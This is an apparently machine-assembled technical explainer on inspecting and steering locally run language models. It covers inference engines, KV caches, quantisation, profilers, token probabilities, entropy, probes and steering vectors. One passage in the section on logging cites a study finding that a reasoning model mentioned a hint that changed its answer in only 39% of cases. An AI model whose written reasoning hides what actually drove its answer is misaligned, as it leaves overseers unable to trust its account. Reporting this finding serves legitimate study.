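# Tools for inspecting and steering language models that run on your own hardware

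## How a language model runs on your own machine, and where it can be observed

An open-weight language model is a set of files that anyone can download and run. The files hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A program called an inference engine loads the weights into memory and uses them to continue a text. Small models run on a laptop, while larger ones need a workstation or a Mac with a lot of memory. People run models this way for privacy, to save money or to work offline. Every intermediate number in the computation also passes through hardware they own, though most of them never look at these numbers. A customer of a hosted service gets only the text and, at best, a few probabilities.

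Most local software discards those numbers and shows the text, the speed and the memory in use. Other tools keep the numbers, put them into readable form, or change them while the model runs. For example, a user might run an 8-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one weight) on a desktop with a 12 GB graphics card. When she asks it for facts, its wrong answers have the same tone as its right ones, so she wants to know when it is guessing. She also wants shorter answers, because it writes three paragraphs where a sentence would do. She needs a way to observe the guessing and control the length, and a readout of speed and memory doesn't help with either.

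### From prompt to next token

The user types a question, such as "Where did this composer study?" The chat program wraps it in the model's chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. A tokeniser then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the engine uses to look up a row in a table called the embedding. The row is a vector, 4,096 numbers long in many models of this size.

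That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, give the standard parts of the model as an embedding followed by a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention module and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms one vector into another), with normalisation and residual connections around them. In the usual arrangement, layer $\ell$ does this:

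$$a_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = a_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(a_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, compares the query with a key for that token and every earlier one, and adds a mix of those tokens' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The MLP works on one token at a time.

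Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. Whatever layer 10 adds is still in the sum at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. This is why a vector recorded in the middle of the model can hold information about the coming answer, and why adding a vector there can change that answer.

After the last layer the engine multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The result is a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every possible next token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

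$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature setting $T$ is 1, the formula gives the model's own distribution, and lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens. The engine then chooses one token, a step called sampling. Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, the server program of the engine llama.cpp, lists nine sampling steps, most of them inactive by default. The active ones keep the 40 highest-scoring tokens, cut that list to the smallest set that holds 95% of the probability, drop any token with less than a twentieth of the most likely token's probability, and apply a temperature of 0.8. The engine draws one of the remaining tokens at random, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

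Suppose the model assigns a probability of 93% to "Vienna", or suppose it assigns 14% to "Vienna", 12% to "Prague", 11% to "Leipzig" and spreads the rest over thirty other cities. Sampling can pick "Vienna" in either case, and the user reads the same sentence. She cares about the difference, but the chat window doesn't display the probabilities, which stay in the graphics card's memory for only a few milliseconds.

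### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model generates text in two phases that use the hardware differently. In prefill, the engine has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process them together in large matrix multiplications. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. An ordinary dense model uses every weight in each decode step, so the engine has to read all the weights from memory for each token. If the weights take up 5 GB and the memory delivers 400 GB a second, decoding one token at a time can't go faster than about 80 tokens a second.

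*Ollama Previews MLX-Powered Mac Runtime for Faster Local AI*, a Particle.news digest of the announcement, reports that in Ollama's own test on a recent Mac, the model read the prompt (prefill) at 1,810 tokens a second and generated text (decode) at 112, a ratio of about sixteen to one. The gap shrinks when the prompt is too short to use the hardware fully. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison ran a Qwen model in llama.cpp. It read a 20-token prompt at 54 tokens a second, then generated 4,444 tokens at about 26 a second, which took nearly three minutes (Willison, 2026).

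Decode would be far slower without the KV cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change once the engine has computed them, and the engine stores them. The cost is memory. Per token, the cache takes

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side. With 32 layers, 8 heads of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, a common shape at 8 billion parameters, that comes to 128 KB a token, or about 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The llama.cpp server stores the cache at 16 bits per number unless the user picks a smaller format, and Debian lists several, down to about 4 bits. Large installations go further and run the two phases on separate machines. vLLM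 (2026) describes a setup in which the prefill machine writes the cache straight into the memory of the decode machine.

Anyone who records activations (the vectors that the model computes at each layer for each token) has to distinguish prefill from decode, because prefill produces a block of vectors, one for each prompt token, while decode produces one new vector per step. Engines also keep the cache of earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. The model computes nothing for the reused part, so a recording tool captures no activations there. If a user asks the same question twice and gets a full recording the first time but a nearly empty one the second, cache reuse is probably the reason.

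### Quantisation

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so 8 billion of them take 16 GB, which is more than the user's card holds. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. A simple scheme takes 32 weights at a time, finds one scale $s$ for the group, and replaces each weight $w$ with a small whole number $q$ such that $w \approx s \cdot q$. With 4 bits for each $q$ and 16 for the shared scale, each weight takes 4.5 bits on average, and the model shrinks to about 4.5 GB.

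Willison quotes Google's figures for its Gemma 3 models, which follow the same arithmetic. The 27-billion-parameter model shrinks from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, and the 12-billion-parameter model from 24 GB to 6.6 GB. Local use has depended on this reduction from the start. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Georgi Gerganov's first notes for llama.cpp, in March 2023, gave the main goal as running a model with 4-bit quantisation on a MacBook. By default, the llama.cpp server now downloads a 4-bit file in GGUF, llama.cpp's own format, when the user names only a model.

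The rounding changes what the model computes, and the size of the change depends on more than the number of bits. Ollama (2026) claims that NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, gives better output than other 4-bit formats, though Ollama is a vendor describing its own product. Formats can also mix precisions. The programmer antirez, known for the database Redis, built an engine for a single large model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, that stores some weights at 2 bits and others at 8, so the model fits into 96 or 128 GB of memory.

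A 4-bit copy and a 16-bit copy of the same model produce slightly different activations and probabilities. Anything built on one copy, such as a detector for wrong answers, therefore needs to be checked again on the other.

### The software between the chat window and the chip

The chat application is at the top of the stack. It stores the conversation and applies the settings. Below it, the inference engine schedules the work and manages the KV cache. The engine runs the model code, which defines the layers of one architecture. Each operation in that code calls a kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics processor (GPU) and does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. At the bottom, the driver passes the kernels to the hardware.

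| Program | Place in the stack | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | application and local server | llama.cpp for GGUF files; its own MLX engine on Apple chips |
| LM Studio, with its newer agent app Bionic | application | a choice of engines, among them llama.cpp and MLX |
| llama.cpp | engine with its own model code and kernels | most GPUs, or the processor alone |
| Hugging Face Transformers | model code in Python, with a basic generation loop | PyTorch, the general framework for neural networks |
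| vLLM | engine for many simultaneous requests | PyTorch and specialised kernels |
| MLX | Apple's counterpart to PyTorch | Apple chips |

The two applications at the top of the table rely at least partly on separate engines, and what a user can observe depends on which engine is running. In June, Ollama announced in *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) that version 0.30 runs GGUF files through llama.cpp, alongside the MLX engine. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator's copy, lists updates to both engines through November and a new model that runs only on Apple chips. So two people who type nearly the same Ollama command may be using different engines.

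According to LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026), Bionic offered four engines by late November (llama.cpp, MLX, oMLX and Splash) and let users choose the engine and version for each model. When LM Studio is also open, it handles local inference instead of Bionic. Bionic can also switch to cloud models (LM Studio, 2026), in which case the user's machine has no activations to inspect.

In February 2026 llama.cpp's team joined Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models and maintains Transformers. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026) describes llama.cpp as the building block for local inference and Transformers as the building block for model definition. In September NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the platform will stay open and will not require NVIDIA hardware.

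vLLM remains a separate project, built for servers, but it has come within reach of desktop users: Docker (2026) describes a plugin that runs it on Macs. It also changes very fast. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts 1,918 code changes in June 2026 alone, and any tool that reaches into the engine's internals has to keep up with that.

A fault in any part of this stack can look like a trait of the model. Willison quotes Gerganov as saying that the chain of components between client and result, which different parties develop, is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". One example came from Ollama in November. Until version 0.40.14, one of its interfaces set the temperature to 1.0 whenever a client program sent none, overriding the value packaged with the model. The user in the example might have found her model more erratic in one program than in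 another and blamed the weights.

Two programs rarely compute exactly the same results from the same weights, even when neither has a bug, because their kernels add numbers in different orders. The vLLM blog reports work that made vLLM's probabilities match a training program's bit for bit. On one of two models, vLLM kept 91% of its speed.

### Four places to look

A user can observe a running model at the hardware, at the text, at the token probabilities and at the activations.

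At the hardware level, a system profiler records which operations ran, how long they took and how much memory they used. You can use it to find out why the model is slow or whether all its layers fit on the graphics card, but it does not record the values the operations computed.

The text shows the model's behaviour. It is enough to settle whether the answers became shorter, since the user can compare answers to the same thirty questions before and after the change. It also helps show whether the model is guessing, but this requires asking the same question repeatedly. The user can ask ten times, each in a fresh conversation, where the composer studied and see whether the city changes.

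Token probabilities from a single run show how strongly the model favoured "Vienna" over the alternatives at that point in the sentence, which those ten runs can only estimate. They do not measure the chance that "Vienna" is correct. A model can assign 93% probability to a common error, and a low probability may only mean that the sentence could have continued in several equally good ways.

Activations can show whether some piece of information is present inside the model, regardless of what the text contains. For example, if the vectors at the end of a question differ between questions the model goes on to answer correctly and those it gets wrong, a warning could appear before the first word of the answer. A person can't interpret a vector of 4,096 raw numbers by reading it, so the user needs labelled examples and a probe, a small classifier that learns the difference from them. Saving one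 vector per layer, for 32 layers at 2 bytes a number, also takes 256 KB of disk space per token, compared with a few bytes for the token itself.

### Reading a value and changing it

At each of the four places, the user can intervene as well as observe. She can move layers on or off the graphics card, rewrite the prompt, change the sampling rules, or add a steering vector to the activations during generation. Observing and intervening support different conclusions. If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones, the activations contain information correlated with error, but that information might only be how obscure the topic is. If answers get shorter when she adds a vector and longer again when she removes it, the vector affects length, though it may affect other things too.

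Reading a model's internal values should not change its output, and usually it doesn't. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running in vLLM. They placed hooks (code that the engine calls at a chosen point of the computation) at many positions and compared the output with that of the untouched model. The two were identical to the last bit at most positions, but the output changed slightly when they copied the attention queries and keys at 16-bit precision. Engines fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel and can keep the values between them at 32 bits, but a hook between those operations forces the engine to write the value out at 16 bits. The difference disappeared at 32-bit precision. They could not read the attention weights at all, because the fused kernel never writes out the full table of them.

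A user can run a similar check at home by setting the engine to always pick the top-scoring token, running a prompt with and without the recording tool, and comparing the tokens and their probabilities. It helps to run the prompt twice without the tool first, because some setups give different results from run to run.

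## What system profilers measure and what they leave out

A user who wants to know more about her running model will first come across hardware readouts. These range from a one-line memory gauge to a trace of every kernel, and she can use them to answer most questions about speed.

### GPU monitors

On machines with an NVIDIA card, the command *nvidia-smi* shows memory use, power draw, temperature and percentage utilisation. AMD and Apple machines have equivalents. For the user's 8-billion-parameter model, it might show 6.6 GB of 12 GB in use, 97% utilisation and a power draw of 170 watts. llama.cpp's *README.md* lists a typical 4-bit file of that size at 4.9 GB, the KV cache for 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB, and working buffers account for the rest of the 6.6 GB. If the monitor showed only 3 GB, the engine would have left some layers on the CPU, which is a common reason for slow answers.

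GPU utilisation is easy to misread because it measures the share of recent time during which at least one kernel was running, regardless of how much of the chip that kernel used. During decoding, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for weights from memory, but the monitor still shows nearly 100%.

### Timings from llama.cpp

The llama.cpp server includes timings in its responses. In the documentation's example, the server reused 236 prompt tokens from its cache, processed 1 new prompt token in 31 ms, and generated 35 tokens in 661 ms (18.9 ms per token, or 52.9 tokens a second).

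The same sample gives a prompt speed of 32 tokens a second, slower than generation, although prefill is normally much faster than decode. Because of the cache, only one prompt token was left to process, so the engine could not process prompt tokens in parallel. The three token counts add up to 272, the number of context tokens the conversation occupies.

The user can also compare the generation speed with the limit set by her hardware's memory bandwidth. At 52.9 tokens a second, the engine reads the 4.9 GB of weights 52.9 times a second, or about 260 GB/s. On a card with 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, that would be 65% of the limit. A speed of 10 tokens a second would be a reason to check whether some layers are running on the CPU.

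The llama.cpp server's `/slots` address shows each conversation while it runs, including the number of tokens generated so far and the current sampling settings. If a client program changes the temperature without telling the user, the change is visible there. Another address, `/metrics`, gives totals over all requests, but only if the user starts the server with the `--metrics` option. Older guides to `/metrics` are out of date because llama.cpp corrected its documentation in May 2026, removing two KV-cache measures and adding four others, including the total seconds spent generating. A dashboard built from the earlier list may therefore have an empty panel for the cache.

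### vLLM's metrics

vLLM publishes many more numbers, in the format of Prometheus, a program that polls servers and stores their readings over time. vLLM's *Metrics* defines the main intervals. Time to first token starts when the request reaches the server's front end and tokenisation begins, so it includes any wait in the queue. The prefill interval starts later, when the engine schedules the request, and ends at the first new token. The decode interval runs from the first token to the last, and the inter-token interval from each new token to the next.

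In a histogram from the same document, the first token arrived within 20 ms for 13 of 140 requests, within 40 ms for 97, and within 100 ms for all of them. The median is therefore between 20 and 40 ms, which a person would experience as immediate. NVIDIA's *vLLM Observability* includes a sample in which the time to first token totals 89.38 seconds over 165 requests, a mean of 0.54 seconds. Long prompts or a queue could cause a delay of that length, and the separate histograms for prefill time and queue time show which did.

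When memory runs short, vLLM can push a request back into the queue and redo its prefill later. If that happens during decode, the user sees the answer stop mid-sentence and then resume, and the metrics show one long gap between tokens. The user can trace the pause to the scheduler by checking the preemption counter.

### PyTorch Profiler and Nsight Systems

Finding out why a step takes 19 ms requires a record of the operations inside it. A Red Hat walk-through (2025) starts with PyTorch Profiler, which is built into vLLM, and then uses NVIDIA's Nsight Systems for more detail on the GPU.

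PyTorch Profiler records each operation with its duration and, by default in vLLM, the lines of code that led to it. Recording memory use and the shapes of tensors (the blocks of numbers the model works on) is optional. With shapes switched on, the entry for one matrix multiplication might list inputs of 1 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 14,336. The 1 means the engine was decoding a single token. During prefill of a 500-token prompt, it would be 500. The profiler records the dimensions of the activations but not their values.

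Nsight Systems works closer to the hardware and adds less overhead. vLLM prints a sample summary in which four matrix-multiplication kernels take 82.7% of the GPU's time, with the largest taking 46.3%, while attention takes 4.1%. The largest kernel has a median duration of 144 microseconds and a mean of 590, probably because it handles both short decode steps and long prefill steps. A small kernel that adds a layer's contribution to the residual stream and normalises the result has a median of 3 microseconds. Optimising the multiplications or using a smaller model would speed up this engine more than optimising the small kernels would.

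These traces take time and disk space. According to vLLM's guide, end users should never turn profiling on, because it slows inference significantly. Writing out the traces of about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter model took around ten minutes on a server GPU.

### Tracing from the operating system

llama.cpp is not built on PyTorch, so PyTorch Profiler can't see inside it. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProfInfer*, use eBPF instead, a facility of the Linux kernel that runs a small program whenever a chosen function starts or returns. Their tracer attaches to the llama.cpp function that processes a batch of tokens, to the one that runs a block of operations on one device, and to the one that executes a single operation. The user doesn't have to modify or recompile llama.cpp. Full tracing slowed decoding by between 1.7% and 4%, and tracing only whole tokens and blocks slowed it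 by 0.1%. The tracer supports processors, some mobile GPUs and one neural accelerator, but not NVIDIA's CUDA, so it would miss most of the work on the user's desktop.

On a small single-board computer running a 1-billion-parameter model, matrix multiplications took more than 97% of the time. Decoding was much faster with two threads than with one, but more threads helped little because the memory was already saturated. With four threads, the processor cores were stalled for more than 80% of their cycles. Each token also took slightly longer than the one before. Zou and colleagues traced this to the two attention multiplications that use the KV cache, which grows with the text.

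For each operation, the tracer logs the name, the dimensions of the inputs and output, and the memory address of the output. The activations are stored at that address, but the tracer doesn't record them because their values don't affect speed.

### Why the meaning of the text leaves no trace

In a dense model, the model's dimensions and the number of tokens in the step determine the size of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying by 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 7. Two texts of equal length, such as a recipe and a legal threat, therefore produce the same list of operations with nearly the same durations when processed from the same starting state. Zou and colleagues concluded that a dense model's dimensions predict its decoding speed, because they found a regular relation between matrix size and time.

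Inference engines rely on the sequence of operations not depending on what the text means. On NVIDIA cards, vLLM records the kernels of one step as a CUDA graph and replays the recording in later steps. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the engine selects a recording by the number of tokens in the batch, the number of requests, and whether every request contributes the same number of tokens. The selection doesn't depend on the text. If the sequence of operations did, replaying a recording made with other text would give wrong answers.

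### Two runs, one of them steered

Suppose a user has a steering vector that makes answers terse. She runs the same prompt twice in llama.cpp, once without the vector and once with it added at layers 8 to 27, using the `--control-vector-scaled` and `--control-vector-layer-range` options that Debian lists. To keep both outputs the same length, she tells the server to ignore the end-of-text token and stop after 200 tokens.

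The plain run multiplies by 225 weight matrices per token, seven in each of 32 layers and one at the output. The steered run does the same and also adds a vector of 4,096 numbers at 20 layers, which makes 81,920 additions per token. The multiplications take about 16 billion operations, two for each weight. For the duration of one such addition, the 3-microsecond kernel in vLLM's sample is a rough yardstick, though it comes from a server card. With llama.cpp's sample speed as the baseline, the two profiles would look like this:

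| Reading | Plain run | Steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 200 | 200 |
| Weight-matrix multiplications per token | 225 | 225 |
| Extra vector additions per token | 0 | 20 |
| Time per token | 18.89 ms | 18.95 ms |
| Total decode time | 3.78 s | 3.79 s |
| Extra memory for the vectors | 0 | 320 KB |

The difference in speed is 0.3%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. An operation-level trace would show the 20 additions, which could confirm that the engine had applied a vector, but not which one. The profile would stay the same if she reversed the sign of every number, so that the vector pushed towards longer answers, or filled the file with random numbers. If the engine folded the vector into an addition it already performs, the trace would not show the 20 extra entries either.

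### Where content does show

Without the forced length, the terse run might stop after 60 tokens and the plain one after 200, and every tool above would show the difference. Output length is the only property of the text that system metrics measure well, and it is the right measurement for the user, who wants shorter answers. She also needs to check why each answer ended, and llama.cpp reports whether generation stopped at the model's end token, at a stop word or at the length limit. In the sample from vLLM's metrics document, 1 request ended by itself and 131 hit the limit, so the average length there mostly reflects the limit. The *README.md* in llama.cpp's benchmark folder describes a load test that fails if too many answers hit the limit. None of these counts distinguishes a short refusal from a short correct answer.

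A model stuck in a loop repeats a phrase until it reaches the token limit or the end of its context. Long outputs that all end at the limit suggest a loop, but a long essay can also reach the limit. Speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, can give a further hint. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists counters for guessed and accepted tokens. If the guesses are copied from earlier text, as in several methods that llama.cpp offers, a loop should push the acceptance rate close to 100%. A request to copy out a document would do the same, so the user still has to read the output to identify a loop.

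The same list includes a counter of requests whose logits contained NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. This counter does depend on computed values, so it can reveal a broken kernel or a damaged weight file, but not a fluent wrong answer.

Mixture-of-experts models are a bigger exception. Their layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router in each layer uses the token's activation to choose a few of them. The weights the engine reads therefore depend on the text. Zou and colleagues traced a Qwen model with 60 experts per layer, of which 4 run for each token. For this operation, their tracer does follow the memory address and read the identity numbers of the chosen experts. There are 487,635 possible combinations at each layer, so the record contains meaningful information about the token.

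The choice of experts also affected the timing. The 4-bit model took 8.9 GB on a board with 8 GB of memory, so the engine had to fetch some experts from disk. The operation's duration rose roughly in proportion to the time since the chosen experts had last run, probably because those idle longest had dropped out of memory. On a machine that holds the whole model, most of these timing differences would disappear. The experts' ID numbers would still be available, but they don't show what each expert does. To learn whether expert 17 is related to guessing, the user would have to collect the numbers over many questions with known answers and test for a relation, as with any other activation data.

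### The gap and its engineering causes

Yu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the right tool for model internals "has largely been a missing piece". Serving systems export hardware metrics, logs and traces, while Nsight Systems and PyTorch Profiler cover kernels, memory and communication. They found only scattered support for reading a model's internal values. Transformers returns some of them, vLLM and SGLang (another serving engine) have limited ways to extract them, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM offers debugging outputs. PyTorch's hooks are flexible, but its documentation presents them as tools for debugging and profiling.

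The DMI-Lib paper introduces its own tool, so its authors had a reason to overstate the gap in existing ones. They also claim that practitioners routinely need data on a model's internals and lack only the infrastructure to collect it, but they cite research applications rather than evidence of what operators ask for. Their description of existing tools is accurate, though. vLLM's list of production metrics has dozens of entries, none of which contains an activation. Logs of prompts and answers don't contain activations either, since they record only text.

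This is partly because an efficient engine avoids keeping intermediate values. A GPU has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a larger, slower main memory. If two operations run as separate kernels, the first writes its result to the main memory and the second reads it back. A fused kernel does both operations and keeps the intermediate result in the fast memory, where other programs can't read it. Attention benefits the most from fusion. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the full table of attention weights has 64 million entries per head. At 2 bytes per entry and 32 heads, that is about 4 GB for a single layer. A fused attention kernel avoids storing the full table by working through it in small tiles.

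CUDA graphs make it harder to insert code. Without them, the CPU launches many kernels for each pass through the model, according to the design notes for xLLM, another inference engine. If a step needs 300 launches at 5 microseconds each, the launches alone take 1.5 ms. A replayed graph starts the whole sequence with one command. The Python code that defines the model doesn't run during replay, so a Python hook attached to a layer may fire while the engine records the graph and then never again. The user could end up with data from the dummy input used for recording and none from her own conversation. Replay also reuses fixed memory addresses, as noted in the code for vLLM's graph wrapper, so each step overwrites the values from the last one. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains that getting close to the full benefit requires putting as much of the workload as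 possible into graphs, which leaves fewer points where outside code can run.

A server batches tokens from many people's requests into one matrix, and the set of requests changes from step to step as answers finish and new prompts arrive. One step can contain 300 prompt tokens from one person, single tokens from twenty others, and padding to fit a recorded graph. To match each row to its request, a recording tool needs information that the scheduler holds outside the model code.

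Memory is also limited. vLLM's sample configuration reserves 90% of the GPU's memory, which would be 10.8 GB on the user's 12 GB card. The KV cache gets whatever part of that the weights and working buffers don't use, so a GPU monitor shows a nearly full card even when the model is idle. Keeping one activation vector per layer on the card would take 256 KB per token, twice as much as the cache needs for the same text.

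The alternative is to move them to main memory as the model runs. At 5,000 tokens a second, a busy server would have to transfer 1.3 GB every second to move one vector per layer, and several times that to move the values inside each layer. DMI-Lib is designed to make these transfers in the background.

Most of these constraints are much weaker at home. At 53 tokens a second, the same recording produces about 14 MB a second, which any desktop can handle, and a single conversation has no batched requests to separate. In vLLM, the user can switch off CUDA graphs, as the project recommends for debugging, though this slows decoding. In llama.cpp, the user can switch off fused attention so that the engine computes the attention scores as a separate step.

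## Observing and controlling a model through its text and token probabilities

A user can learn and change a good deal about her model without reading its activations. All four engines and applications discussed below provide text and token probabilities, which take almost no extra work to collect. A probe or a steering vector is worth building only if it works better than methods that use these outputs.

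### Logging what went in and what came out

A log that contains only the question and the answer is often useless a week later, because the same question can get a different answer for reasons the log doesn't record.

The first thing to record is the prompt after templating, since a wrong or missing marker can ruin the answers. The llama.cpp server's `/apply-template` endpoint returns the finished string without running the model. Its `/tokenize` endpoint lists the tokens in a string, which helps catch a duplicate start-of-text token added by both the template and the server. Debian also lists a debugging option for the server, `--log-prompts-dir`, that writes prompts to a folder. LM Studio's `lms log stream` command prints the exact strings that enter and leave the model. Ollama's `raw` mode skips the template, so if the user writes the markers in a script, the script contains the exact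 prompt.

Users should log the settings that the server reports back, because these can differ from the ones they sent. llama.cpp returns the settings with each answer, after discarding invalid values. Looking up the defaults later is risky because the documentation may be inconsistent. An older copy of llama.cpp's server guide gives the default top-p as 0.9 in one list and 0.95 in another, and the default repetition penalty as both 1.0 and 1.1.

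The seed is the starting value of the random number generator that picks the tokens. llama.cpp's default is −1, which means a random seed. Its sample output shows this as 4294967295, which is −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit integer, so a log with that number doesn't contain the seed the run used. Even a fixed seed may not reproduce an answer, because prefill and decode can give slightly different logits, and reusing the prompt cache changes which of the two computes a token. Setting `cache_prompt` to false removes that source of variation.

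Many models write reasoning text before the answer, and a logger that saves only the answer field loses it. Ollama returns the reasoning in a field called `thinking`, and llama.cpp can return it in `reasoning_content`. In LM Studio the field depends on the model. The reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed its answer, DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, mentioned the hint in its reasoning 39% of the time.

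Tool calls, in which the model asks a program to run a search or open a file, also need logging in raw form. According to its *API Changelog*, LM Studio converts tool names to a standard format before the model receives them. Versions before 0.3.18 also lost some parallel tool calls when a call arrived in several pieces. A user who logged only the parsed calls would have blamed the model for the missing ones. In llama.cpp, `--skip-chat-parsing` leaves the reasoning and tool calls in the text where the model wrote them.

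Tracing tools such as Langfuse and MLflow save work when a script makes many calls. Both are open source and run on the user's own machine. They store each task as a tree of model calls and tool calls, with the input, output and duration of each. Willison's command-line program LLM is simpler and saves prompts and responses to a database file. All three normally record what the application sent, before the engine applied the template, so they don't replace the engine's own log. Any of these logs also holds private conversations in readable form, which matters to someone who runs models locally for privacy.

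### Requesting token probabilities

The engines report probabilities as natural logarithms, so a logprob of $x$ means a probability of $e^x$. LM Studio (2026) gives an example in which a model names a company from its logo. "Google" has a logprob of −0.0000242, which is a probability of 99.998%. "Search" has −10.63, about 1 in 41,000, and "Alphabet" has −21.6, about 4 in ten billion.

| Program | Fields in the request | What comes back for each token |
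|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | `n_probs` | the N most likely tokens |
| Ollama | `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` | the chosen token and up to 20 of the most likely |
| LM Studio | `include` with `message.output_text.logprobs`, and `top_logprobs` | the chosen token and the most likely ones |
| vLLM | `logprobs` | the chosen token and the N most likely, or the whole vocabulary at −1 |

Ollama added logprobs in version 0.12.11, in November 2025, and its *Generate a response* now includes them in the interface. Ollama returns only the chosen token's logprob, and not those of the alternatives, unless the user sets `top_logprobs`. LM Studio added logprobs to its `/v1/responses` endpoint in version 0.3.39, in January 2026. The parameters in LM Studio's *Chat Completions*, which covers an older endpoint that many programs still use, don't include logprobs.

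A tool can report token probabilities from before or after the sampling rules change them. By default, vLLM returns the model's raw values, before temperature and penalties are applied. llama.cpp returns the values after sampling if the user sets `post_sampling_probs`. If "Vienna" has a probability of 93% and no other token has more than 2%, llama.cpp's default cut-offs leave only "Vienna", and with this setting its reported probability becomes 100%. The user therefore needs the raw values to detect when the model is guessing.

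vLLM can also score text that the model didn't write. With `prompt_logprobs`, the user can submit "He studied in Vienna" and "He studied in Leipzig" and compare the probabilities of the two endings. A city name can take several tokens, in which case she adds their logprobs. Another field, `logprob_token_ids`, returns the values for up to 128 tokens of her choice, however unlikely they are.

### Entropy, and why it doesn't measure truth

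Entropy condenses a distribution into one number. For probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the terms are 0.137, 0.216 and 0.216, and the entropy is about 0.57 bits. With 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 the terms are 0.529, 0.521 and 0.521, which gives about 1.57 bits. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to picture, as the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. It is 1.5 in the first case and almost exactly 3 in the second.

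A short list of alternatives can make the entropy look too low. If the model's answer to the composer question has 14% on "Vienna", 12% on "Prague", 11% on "Leipzig" and the other 63% spread evenly over thirty other cities, the full entropy is 4.6 bits. A user who requests three alternatives and treats the rest as a single option gets 1.5 bits. She should check the total probability of the alternatives on her list and request more if it is too low.

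Where the user measures entropy also matters. Most tokens in a sentence are predictable from grammar, so an average over the whole answer dilutes the one token she cares about. Once a reasoning model has written "Leipzig" in its reasoning, it repeats the city in the final answer with a probability near 100%, even if the city was a toss-up when it first appeared. She should therefore measure the entropy at that first appearance.

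Common errors and answers to questions with false premises can have low entropy, just as a common error can have a 93% probability. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found that even when a model could answer a question correctly, slightly changing the wording around it sometimes led the model to give a wrong answer with high certainty. An alarm based on entropy would miss these errors.

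Uncertainty still gives some information about error, and the best-known method for getting more uses only text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. This removes uncertainty about wording, such as whether to begin with "He" or "The composer". They scored each method by the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and ordinary entropy 0.69. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and gives an entropy of zero to an error that the model repeats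 every time.

The user can do this at home with the ten fresh conversations described earlier. If seven answers give Vienna, two Prague and one Leipzig, the entropy over cities is 1.16 bits. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one. To be worth using, a probe on activations would have to match this result with less computation, or detect errors that this method misses because the model repeats them across conversations.

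### Repeated tests

To learn how often her model fails, the user needs many questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, automates the asking and scoring. The user supplies a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver (the steps that produce an answer, which can be a single model call) and a scorer. Inspect can run the model through Ollama, vLLM, Transformers or a Python version of llama.cpp. It can repeat each question a chosen number of times, and it saves every prompt, answer and score in a log she can browse.

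Suppose 100 trials produce no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but if it were $p$, the chance of 100 clean trials would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

so at 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. To get the bound below 1%, she would need 299 clean trials. Three failures in 100 would give an upper bound of 7.6%.

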